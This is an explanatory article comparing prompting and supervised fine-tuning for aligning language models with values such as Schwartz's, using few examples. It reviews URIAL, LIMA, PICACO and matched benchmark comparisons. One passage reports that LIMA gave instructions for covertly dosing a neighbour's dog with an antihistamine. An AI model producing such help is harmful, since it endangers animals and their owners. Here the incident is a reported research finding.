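# Prompting versus fine-tuning a language model toward human values when data is scarce

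## What is the difference between prompting a model toward a value and fine-tuning it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers it applies to that text, so anyone who wants its answers to reflect a particular value can change either one. In-context alignment adds instructions or example answers to the model's prompt and leaves the weights as they are. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the weights through further training, which raises the probability that the model assigns to a set of example answers.

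The choice between prompting and fine-tuning is hardest to settle when examples are scarce, which here means three to about 5,000. The prompting recipe URIAL uses three, and the fine-tuning dataset LIMA has 1,000. By comparison, OpenAI used roughly 13,000 human-written examples to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Newer systems often train on millions.

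### What the model computes

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller probabilities to thousands of others. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes the probabilities again. This repeats until a token that marks the end is picked.

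Developers first train a model's weights on trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) uses the term base model for a model with only this training, and instruct model for one trained further to follow instructions. A base model continues whatever text it is given. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake, so a base model given a question and the word "Answer:" may produce a wrong answer and then the explanation, because that is a plausible way for the text to continue. Given the sentence "Please respect tradition", it may carry on with more requests of that sort, whereas an instruct model is far more likely to comply.

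### Prompting leaves the weights fixed

Let $x$ be the user's question, $y$ the answer, $\theta$ the weights, and $e$ whatever text somebody has added to the question. Without the addition, the model's answers are samples from $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. With it, they are samples from

$$p_\theta(y \mid e, x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid e, x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The weights are the same in both cases. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PICACO*, treat in-context alignment as a search for the $e$ that makes answers conform best to a chosen set of values. It can be a meta-instruction, meaning a fixed instruction that stands before every user query ("Embody Security and Conformity in your response" is one of theirs). It can also consist of demonstrations, which are example questions with their answers, or of both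 together.

A prompt affects a model's output because the probability of each new token depends on all the text before it. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025) measured this effect in a 13-billion-parameter model without moral guardrails. The model wrote the next turn of 1,000 short dialogues, once under a neutral prompt and once under a prompt that named a value and asked for a reply in line with it. A separate classifier was used to check the replies for that value. In 697 of the dialogues, it had found no support for tradition beforehand. The neutral prompt added tradition to 266 of these, and the value prompt added it to 516. The paper's overall score for tradition, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 with the neutral prompt and 0.83 with the value prompt. The counts are rough because the classifier is right only 73% of the time on this value,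 but the model's weights were identical in both runs, so the difference can only come from the prompt.

### Fine-tuning moves them

SFT starts from the weights the model already has and a dataset of $N$ questions $x_i$, each with an example answer $y_i$. Training searches for weights that lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}).$$

The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token of every example answer. A token adds 3.0 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.05, 0.7 if the probability was 0.5, and nothing if it was 1. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) stresses that pre-training uses the same loss. The one difference, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that SFT counts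 only the tokens of the answer, not those of the question.

In one step of training, the training program gives the model a question with its example answer. At each position in the answer, the model computes the probability of the correct next token given the correct tokens before it. The program adds up the loss, then calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Finally, the program changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on its slope and a setting called the learning rate. If the model gets the same question again, the example answer is a little more probable than before, and all other answers together are less probable by the same amount.

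The model uses the same weights for every question, so a fine-tuning step also changes answers that nobody trained on. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an approximation for this spillover, at least for the first token of an answer. The change in the model's predictions on another prompt is roughly proportional to the learning rate, the error on the training example, and the similarity between the two prompts. It also depends on the model's current predictions for the other prompt. Similarity is measured using the model's gradients, so two prompts that look unrelated to a person may still be similar. According to the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), this similarity stays fairly stable during training. SFT on a handful of examples needs spillover to change more than a handful of answers, but whoever writes the examples has little control over which other answers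 change.

An epoch is one pass of training over the whole dataset. With eight examples and an update after each, an epoch is only eight steps, and people with small datasets often run several epochs.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 instead trains two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers in total and adds their product to the original.

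Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives it only answers to imitate. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, Jiang (2025) calls this an inherent limitation of SFT, since the data doesn't show what a worse answer looks like. Preference tuning widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Its best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), measures that gap relative to a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model made before tuning.

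### Eight conversations, used both ways

Jiang and colleagues prepared eight demonstrations for a set of values they label Confucianism (benevolence, conformity, tradition and security). GPT-4o drafted the answers, and the researchers edited them until they scored well. One demonstration completes the sentence "My duty is..." with an answer about "adapting beneficial traditions in modern contexts" and putting family and friends first. Suppose someone has eight conversations like this, all showing respect for tradition, and wants a model to bring the same attitude to a new question, such as whether to skip a grandmother's memorial dinner for a concert.

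The first option is to paste the eight conversations into the prompt, above the new question. Jiang and colleagues paste three at a time, drawn at random from their eight. With several answers that give weight to custom in the prompt, the model is more likely to begin its own answer with what the dinner means to the family. The conversations sit in a text file, where anyone with access can read them or swap one out. The application has to send them again with every question, and each time they take up part of the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. If the operator deletes them, the model again samples its answers in new conversations from $p_\theta(y \mid x)$.

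Fine-tuning uses the same eight conversations as training data. The program takes its eight steps, or a few dozen over several epochs, and afterward the user can send the question about the dinner without the conversations. If the training worked, the answer still leans toward tradition because the lean is now in the weights, either as a slight change spread over billions of numbers or, with LoRA, as a small separate file of matrices. Neither form stores the lean as readable text. To undo the training, the operator has to restore a saved copy of the old weights or detach the LoRA matrices.

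Values are also easier to change in a prompt than in the weights. Adding a value to the prompt takes a new paragraph, while adding one to the weights takes new examples and another training run. Abbo and Belpaeme's main objection to fine-tuning is that the trained values stay fixed when the people in the conversation, or the norms of the situation, call for something else. That is an advantage for an operator who wants the same values in every conversation. The two methods can also be combined, since a fine-tuned model still takes a prompt, and context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it behaves with one.

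### Which values, and who keeps score

Researchers use "value alignment" for at least three targets. The most common is general helpfulness and harmlessness, which means the model should do what the user asks without insulting people, stereotyping them unfairly, leaking private information or helping with crime. Instruct models have usually had a good deal of training toward this, so a prompt or a small dataset builds on a model that already does well.

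Another target is one or more named values. Many studies take these from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which distinguishes ten values by the goal behind each.

| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards |
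| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |

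Schwartz (2022) arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Security, conformity and tradition are opposite self-direction and stimulation, while power and achievement are opposite universalism and benevolence. Hedonism belongs partly with stimulation and partly with achievement, and its conflict with tradition is nearly universal. Schwartz notes that people do pursue competing values, but through different acts at different times. A model asked to show both tradition and hedonism in one answer has to combine values that people mostly avoid pursuing in the same act.

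The remaining target is the judgement of a particular population. A developer may want a model to rate how acceptable an act is as people in one country would, whether or not the developer agrees with them. The model does well if its ratings are close to those people's recorded judgements, such as survey answers.

No such record exists for "respect for tradition" in free-form advice, so researchers mostly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Jiang and colleagues give their judge the question, the answer and a definition of each intended value. The judge rates the answer from 1 to 5 on each value, with a short reason, and the average of these ratings is the conformity score. They found that some answers scored well on Schwartz's values merely by naming them and adding generalities, so for these values they multiply the score by a relevance rating and divide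 by five. An answer with 4 for conformity and 3 for relevance therefore gets 2.4. Three people also scored a tenth of the test data by hand, and their highest reported agreement with the judge was 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This is encouraging because much of this literature depends on LLM judges.

Scores also depend on which values are targeted. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given only the question, scored 3.89 on eight helpful and harmless values and 2.66 on a liberal set (universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation). Part of this gap comes from the relevance deduction, which applies only to the liberal set.

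### Testing on new cases

A model's score on its training examples is weak evidence of how well it will handle new cases. Overfitting means improving on the training examples while getting worse, or no better, on new cases of the same task. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces part of the problem to the SFT loss, which on a small dataset pushes the model toward the few answers in the training data and away from other plausible ones. There are many respectful ways to answer the question about the memorial dinner, but a training example contains only one. The usual check is to hold some examples back from training and test on those, but with only eight examples, this leaves very few for either purpose.

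An out-of-distribution test uses cases that differ in kind from the training set, whereas held-out examples still resemble it. Jiang and colleagues tuned their prompts for Schwartz's values on readers' dilemmas from a newspaper ethics column, unfinished sentences and questions written to provoke value judgements. They then tested the prompts on 72 prompts from another benchmark that included creative writing and replies to online threads. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) treat robustness to such shifts as part of reliability in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. This is reasonable, since people who use the model will ask about things the eight conversations don't cover.

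## How far does a prompt get, and when does fine-tuning overtake it?

The case for prompting with a handful of examples rests largely on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment training only teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with users. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a strong base model, perhaps without changing its weights.

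Zhou and colleagues created LIMA by fine-tuning a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples: 750 from online forums, 200 they wrote themselves and 50 from an existing dataset. The questions varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared LIMA with other models on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no clear difference in 43% of cases against GPT-4, and in 65% against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Training a smaller model on 16 times as much data from one forum did not improve it, but filtering the answers for quality raised its average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

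LIMA did less well on harmful requests, which only 13 of its 1,000 training examples covered. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA gave instructions for dosing the dog with an antihistamine.

The hypothesis also fits results on reasoning tasks poorly. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Llama-3 8B fine-tuned on 1,000 maths problems did far better at maths than the same model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and the same happened with multi-step questions. This is hard to explain if a base model lacks only a chat assistant's style.

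### Three examples and no training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, sought more direct evidence by measuring how often alignment training changes the model's choice of token. They had an aligned model, Llama-2-7B-chat, answer 1,000 questions by always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

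The remaining tokens were mostly words of style and caution, such as "However", "cannot" and "Here". Both models usually produced the same words for the facts of an answer. The differences were concentrated near the start of an answer, and two other pairs of models showed a similar pattern.

These percentages understate the effect of alignment training. The base model always sees the text that the aligned model has written so far, so it benefits from every earlier choice. An answer that begins with "I cannot" and one that begins with "Here are" may differ in only a token or two by this measure, even though one refuses and the other complies. The measurement does support the claim that a base model, given the right opening, will mostly continue as the aligned model would, and a prompt can supply that opening.

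Lin and colleagues built such a prompt, URIAL, which is 1,011 tokens long. It has a short set of rules (be helpful, honest and harmless, and decline where necessary) followed by three example questions with answers. The answers open by greeting the user or addressing the question, use numbered points where appropriate, and end with a friendly summary. One question asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer sympathises with the user, declines, and suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft.

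URIAL's developers tested the prompt on 1,000 queries they selected, and OpenAI models rated each answer from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, depth and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare question template, 3.18 with plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL, while its chat version averaged 4.47. The biggest gain over plain examples was in safety, which rose from 1.97 to 4.29. With stronger base models, URIAL outperformed fine-tuning. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, while its instruct version scored 4.44, and for Llama-2-70B the figures were 4.74 and 4.67.

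That is a strong result for a page or two of text, but Lin and colleagues said fine-tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

### URIAL against instruct models

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on an established benchmark, MT-Bench, and included many models that Lin and colleagues had not used. MT-Bench has 80 questions on subjects from coding to role-play, each with a follow-up question, and GPT-4 scores both answers from 1 to 10. The scores below are from six of the nine pairs of models the paper compared.

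| Model | URIAL, first turn | Instruct, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Instruct, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

In all nine pairs, the instruct model had a higher average score over both turns than URIAL. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 6.13 with URIAL and 8.00 for the instruct model. On the first turn, URIAL scored higher with only two models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own tests.

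Better instruct training surely explains part of the gap on newer models, but it can't explain all of it, because Llama-3-70B is a stronger base model than Llama-2-70B but had a lower average with URIAL (6.40 against 7.11). Zhao and colleagues suspect that the best demonstrations differ between base models, so the three examples that Lin and colleagues chose for older models may suit newer ones less well.

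The gap also varies by subject. On Llama-3.1-8B, URIAL scored 3.25 in maths and the instruct model 6.50, but in the humanities they scored 9.00 and 9.80. Advice about values is more like the humanities questions, so the overall averages probably overstate how far prompting would fall behind the instruct model on such advice.

The comparison gave the two methods very different amounts of data. URIAL has three examples, while the instruct models went through their developers' full training, in many cases with preference data as well. The scores in the table show that a short prompt on a base model is no substitute for a finished instruct model, but they don't show whether someone with 30 examples should prompt or train.

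### What in the prompt does the work?

Zhao and colleagues then examined URIAL's components and found that some of its success came not from the prompt but from Lin and colleagues' decoding settings, which control how each token is sampled. Temperature determines how readily sampling departs from the most probable token, and at 0 it never does. Top-p restricts the choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely.

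URIAL uses a temperature of 0, a top-p of 1 and a repetition penalty of 1.15. With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns with no examples and 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. At a temperature of 1, the base model's scores fell sharply even with the prompt, probably because the sampler then sometimes picks very improbable tokens and the text degenerates. The instruct model did about equally well at every setting. So one effect of fine-tuning is to make good answers so probable that the model depends much less on careful sampling than a base model does. A comparison of the two methods at a single, arbitrary temperature may therefore reflect the choice of temperature rather than the methods themselves.

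The rules in the prompt made no clear difference to the scores, but the examples did. To test why, Zhao and colleagues broke the link between the examples' questions and answers, both in URIAL's three-example prompt and in a longer prompt with six examples. The table gives the first-turn scores.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
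|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same subject | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers from other subjects | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

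With three examples, the answers alone worked nearly as well as full question-answer pairs. The model seems to pick up mainly the style of a good answer from them. Mismatched pairs usually did worse than an empty prompt, and with six examples the damage could be severe. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 2.13 on a scale that starts at 1. Earlier research on classification found that random labels in the demonstrations did little harm, but that clearly does not hold for open-ended answers. A person with eight conversations about tradition would do better to leave out a doubtful one than to include it.

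### More examples soon stop helping

Lin and colleagues found little benefit in going from three examples to eight. With Llama-2-7B, safety improved from 4.29 to 4.97, but every other rating fell slightly. Since newer models can take far longer prompts, Zhao and colleagues tried many more examples. They drew them at random from SkillMix, a dataset of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers generated with GPT-4-Turbo, and used up to about 50 in the prompt for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and up to 250 for Llama-3.1-8B.

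First-turn scores rose up to about 20 examples and were flat beyond 30, though Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse with more than 100. Results were similar on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0. It uses 805 single-turn prompts to measure how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4-Turbo's, with a correction for length. Llama-3.1-8B won 3.0% of comparisons with no examples, 11.6% with three, 15.1% with ten and 15.5% with fifty.

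Choosing examples well helped more than adding more of them. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 SkillMix examples one at a time as a fourth demonstration after URIAL's three, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. The fourth raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61, and the next two raised it to 7.81, still below the instruct model's 8.27. This search is poorly suited to someone with scarce data because it needs 100 candidates and a full benchmark run for each one. It also selected examples using the same questions on which the scores were reported. On AlpacaEval, which wasn't used in the search, the gains were smaller and less consistent, and the chosen examples did not reliably help other base models.

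Prompting does not always plateau. Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, translated from English into ten languages with little training data and found that results kept improving as they added examples, up to 1,000. Fifty examples chosen for their similarity to the sentence being translated worked about as well as 250 random ones. In translation, each new example can bring words and grammar that the model doesn't know. In instruction following, Zhao and colleagues conjecture, the model mainly infers a style of response, which a few examples are enough to show. If so, the number of demonstrations worth including for a value would depend on how much of that value is style and how much is knowledge of what it requires in a particular case, though nobody has measured this directly.

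### The same examples in the prompt and in training

For small datasets, the most useful comparison in Zhao and colleagues' work gives both methods the same number of examples from the same source. They fine-tuned two base models, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, on between 3 and 4,000 SkillMix examples and compared the results with prompts that held as many examples as would fit. They repeated the training on five random draws of the data for Mistral and three for Llama.

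On Mistral, prompting and fine-tuning performed almost equally well on first turns with up to 50 examples. With more examples, fine-tuning kept improving and nearly caught up with the official instruct model. Prompting could not be compared beyond that point because about 50 examples fill Mistral's 32,000-token context window. A longer window would probably not have changed much, since the prompting curve was already so flat.

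The result was different for Llama-3.1-8B. Prompting scored higher than fine-tuning with 3 to 30 examples, and did best with 20 to 30. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 or 4,000 examples, about a hundred times as many, to match that best score. Fine-tuning on a few examples also helped this model, but less than putting them in the prompt.

Fine-tuning overtook prompting somewhere above 50 examples for one model and near 2,000 for another of similar size, so these results don't support a rule of thumb such as "train once you have 100 examples". Data quality mattered for both methods. When Zhao and colleagues replaced SkillMix with Evol-Instruct, an older dataset of lower quality, prompting and fine-tuning both did clearly worse at every dataset size.

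They were surprised that the smallest training runs, which went over as few as three examples six times, didn't overfit. On Mistral, training on three examples worked about as well on first turns as putting three in the prompt. This finding deserves some weight because overfitting is the usual reason to rule out training on a handful of examples. But it also depends on a low learning rate and few updates. For Mistral, the rate was a fifth of the one that Zhou and colleagues started with for LIMA, and three examples over six epochs come to only about a dozen updates. A higher rate or many more epochs might well have changed the result.

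A dozen updates nevertheless changed the model throughout. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the vocabulary is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

A prompt mostly changes how an answer starts, while even a little fine-tuning changes the model's predictions throughout. Researchers fed 25 SkillMix answers, token by token, to a base model and three altered versions of it, and measured how far each version's predictions diverged from the base model's, with zero meaning identical. With URIAL in the prompt, the divergence dropped to about zero after the first few tokens, because by then the beginning of the answer already shows the base model what style to continue in. After fine-tuning on just three examples, the divergence never settled at zero and was larger on average. After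 4,000 examples, it was larger still.

### Follow-up questions

The two methods differ most on the second turn of a conversation. All the SkillMix examples have one question and one answer, so a follow-up is a new kind of task for both methods. Fine-tuning on more examples improved the model's second answers, and on Mistral they almost reached the level of the instruct model. With prompting, each addition to the prompt made second answers worse, until they fell below those of the base model with no examples.

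Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model copying the style of the demonstrations too closely. The layout of the prompt may also contribute. In a list of unrelated questions, each with a complete answer, no item refers back to an earlier one. A follow-up such as "make it shorter" therefore looks like another separate item, and a longer list strengthens that pattern.

Two-turn demonstrations recovered some of the lost performance. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question and answer to each of URIAL's three examples, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the original URIAL examples and adding three two-turn SkillMix examples under a separate heading raised it to 6.71. Adding six SkillMix examples worked no better than adding three. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the best result was 6.31, up from 5.55. Both models still scored about a point below their instruct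 versions, which reached 7.73 and 7.21.

Training has this problem too. LIMA was also trained only on single questions, and in 6 of 10 live conversations it stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the 1,000 examples and trained again from the base model. Failures dropped from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. With either method, a small dataset for a conversational assistant should include some conversations, because somebody who asks whether to skip a grandmother's memorial dinner will rarely stop at one question. The need is greater with prompting, where single questions and answers do active harm.

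### Imitating an aligned model

Benchmark scores don't show whether a prompted base model gives the same kind of answer as an aligned model or reaches a similar score in some other way. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the answers directly. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models and two sets of open-ended questions, one of requests for advice and information and the other of controversial questions. They measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of distinct word stems found in both by the number found in either.

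They then tried a series of prompts, each with more information about the aligned model. Demonstrations with answers by the aligned model gave closer imitations than URIAL's human-written ones, and demonstrations on similar questions gave closer imitations still. With the best prompt, Llama 2's answers to the first set of questions had a similarity of 0.33 to those of Llama 2 Chat, about the same as the 0.34 between two answers by Llama 2 Chat to the same question. On the controversial questions, the similarity was 0.31, compared with 0.36 between two answers by Llama 2 Chat.

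Lake and colleagues take this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, and it shows that the base model can produce such answers without any change to its weights. But the best prompt included a summary of the answer it was meant to imitate, which nobody has when the question is new. The comparison also favored the base model, because they used the closest of its five attempts but an average for the aligned model. An ordinary prompt brought out only part of the base model's ability. On the controversial questions, the base Llama 2 scored 2.21 for helpfulness without examples and 4.00 with URIAL alone, while the chat version scored 4.78.

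### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the matched comparison on models newer than Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, which are both small and more than two years old. The numbers of examples at which training overtook prompting therefore come from those two models and could be quite different for a current one. Several later studies test parts of the question.

*In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) tests URIAL on other base models and in four languages, and compares it with the developers' instruct models. The scores below are averages of five quality ratings from 1 to 5, excluding safety. In English, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.85 with URIAL, and its instruct version scored 4.62. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the gap was about twice as wide, 2.70 against 4.20, and 13% of the prompted answers were unusable because they never ended or contained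 unrequested code. With EuroLLM 9B, a European multilingual model, the two scored almost the same, 4.27 and 4.29. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest this may be because the Llama instruct models had preference tuning and the EuroLLM ones did not. If so, a good prompt may match supervised fine-tuning alone and fall behind only when preference tuning is added.

Their results also fit the plateau. Six or twelve demonstrations were usually somewhat better than three, and 24 often made things worse, in EuroLLM's case probably because the prompt exceeded its context window of 4,096 tokens. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that performance rises with the number of examples in the prompt, peaks and then declines. In that study, three examples in the prompt did as well as tuning on 5,000, and tuning kept improving with more data. This resembles the result for Llama-3.1-8B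 more than the one for Mistral.

*RIDE* (2025) reports a more favourable result for prompting. Given demonstrations rewritten in a carefully chosen style, base Mistral-7B-v0.1 outperformed its instruct version on three datasets. That instruct model is a fairly weak baseline, since it is one of the few that URIAL had already beaten on first turns.

The nearest thing to a new test of the crossover is by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They think that the old hypothesis was too vague to test, and replace it with a quantity. Take a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that uses the model and reaches the target:

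$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}.$$

The hypothesis is then that this length is small for many tasks that are hard without the model. The program can contain a prompt, training examples with the code to fine-tune on them, or finished LoRA matrices, and all three can be compared by their length in bits. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the measured lengths are upper bounds on it.

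Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured this for three base models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, on school maths, English-to-French translation and instruction-following that can be checked automatically. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, fine-tuning on part of the data was best at medium lengths, and LoRA matrices were best among the longest. Zhao and colleagues found the same order on older models with a different measure. For Olmo3 32B, a 545-byte program reached 72.2% on the maths test and one about 275 times as long reached 78.4%, so very little information was enough for most of the performance it reached. However, none of the three tasks involves values, and the crossover is measured in bits, which don't translate directly into a number of conversations.

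*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and aligned models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but presents evidence that reasoning ability may be less superficial in models trained to reason at length before they answer. Demonstrations of tone may therefore help less than they did in the tests with URIAL when applying a value takes deliberation.

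### Starting from an instruct model

Nearly all these experiments start from a base model, but most people who want to steer a model toward a value start from one that already follows instructions. General-purpose demonstrations do little to improve such a model. When Zhao and colleagues added URIAL to the start of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2's prompt, the model's first-turn score fell from 7.92 to 7.58 and its second-turn score from 7.18 to 6.48. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 instruct models on simple, self-contained instructions. Three demonstrations increased the share of acceptable answers for only 12 of them, and the gains were small. Larger models did not benefit more consistently than smaller ones.

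Vergara-Browne and colleagues saw something similar after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an instruct model. On the maths and instruction tests, lengthening programs beyond about 1.25 kilobytes hardly changed how the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B performed, whether the extra length went into prompts, training data or LoRA matrices. The models' developers had used training data for both tests in post-training, which may partly explain this.

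These models already had extensive training in the behaviour that the demonstrations were meant to bring out, but models don't have that much training in every value. Although GPT-3.5-Turbo is also an instruct model, its unprompted answers scored low on Jiang and colleagues' liberal values, so a prompt that names those values could improve its answers much more.

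## What happened when both were used to give a model a set of values?

Jiang and colleagues tried both prompting and fine-tuning on GPT-3.5-Turbo. They focused mainly on prompting and developed PICACO, a method that automatically searches for a meta-instruction that serves several values at once. In a short additional experiment, they fine-tuned the same model on 1,500 to 2,000 examples and scored the results the same way.

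The experiments used five sets of values. Confucianism and the liberal set each combine four of Schwartz's values. Helpfulness combines coherence, complexity, verbosity (the amount of detail) and helpfulness itself. Harmlessness combines non-toxicity, fairness, information safety and responsible use. The largest set combines all eight values from the helpfulness and harmlessness sets.

### One instruction for several values

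An instruction that lists several values often produces an answer that reflects only some of them, a problem Jiang and colleagues call the instruction bottleneck. In one of their examples, a model had to complete a sentence in a way that showed benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. Its answer mentioned family time, traditions and helping the community, but nothing about security. The answer still scored 4.125 out of 5, so an answer can have a good average score even when it leaves out one of the values.

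Scores also tended to fall as the researchers increased the number of helpful and harmless values from two to four, six and eight. These values are mostly compatible, so the bottleneck can occur without a conflict between values. For values that seriously conflict, Jiang and colleagues show a few example answers and sketch an untested extension of the method.

### What the search maximises

Let $v_1, \dots, v_K$ be the intended values and $V$ all of them together. PICACO looks for the instruction $e$ that maximises a quantity called conditional total correlation:

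$$\mathrm{TC}_e(V, y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} I_e(v_k; y \mid x) - I_e(V; y \mid x).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the answer $y$ reduces uncertainty about something else. The sum is the information the answer gives about each value separately, and the last term subtracts the information it gives about all of them jointly. Information that two values share is counted twice in the sum and once in the joint term, so the difference favours answers in which the same content bears on several values. For example, advice to attend a grandmother's memorial dinner out of love and respect serves both benevolence and tradition.

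Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a model like GPT-3.5-Turbo, so Jiang and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound and maximise that. For each question $x$, the bound is

$$\beta \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(y \mid e, x)}[\log q(v_k \mid x, y)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(y \mid e, x)}[\log r(s \mid x, y)] + \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(y \mid x)}[\log r(s \mid x, y)],$$

and the search averages it over all questions.

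The part with $q$ rewards conformity. GPT-4o-mini rates how well an answer reflects each value, and the program converts the ratings into probabilities that add up to 1 across the values. The sum of their logarithms is higher when the probabilities are more even. With two values, the sum is −1.39 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and −2.41 for 0.9 and 0.1. The constant $\beta$ sets how much conformity counts relative to the rest.

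The part with a minus sign penalises stock phrases. For Schwartz's values, $s$ is a text in which the target model explains the values in general terms. The program measures how similar the answer is to this text and to the question, and calculates

$$r = 1 + \mathrm{sim}(s, y) - \mathrm{sim}(x, y).$$

An answer with a similarity of 0.8 to the explanation and 0.3 to the question gets an $r$ of 1.5, while one with similarities of 0.4 and 0.7 gets an $r$ of 0.7. The search ranks the second answer higher, which is closer to the question. Since $r$ can exceed 1, it is not strictly a probability, but it still works as a penalty.

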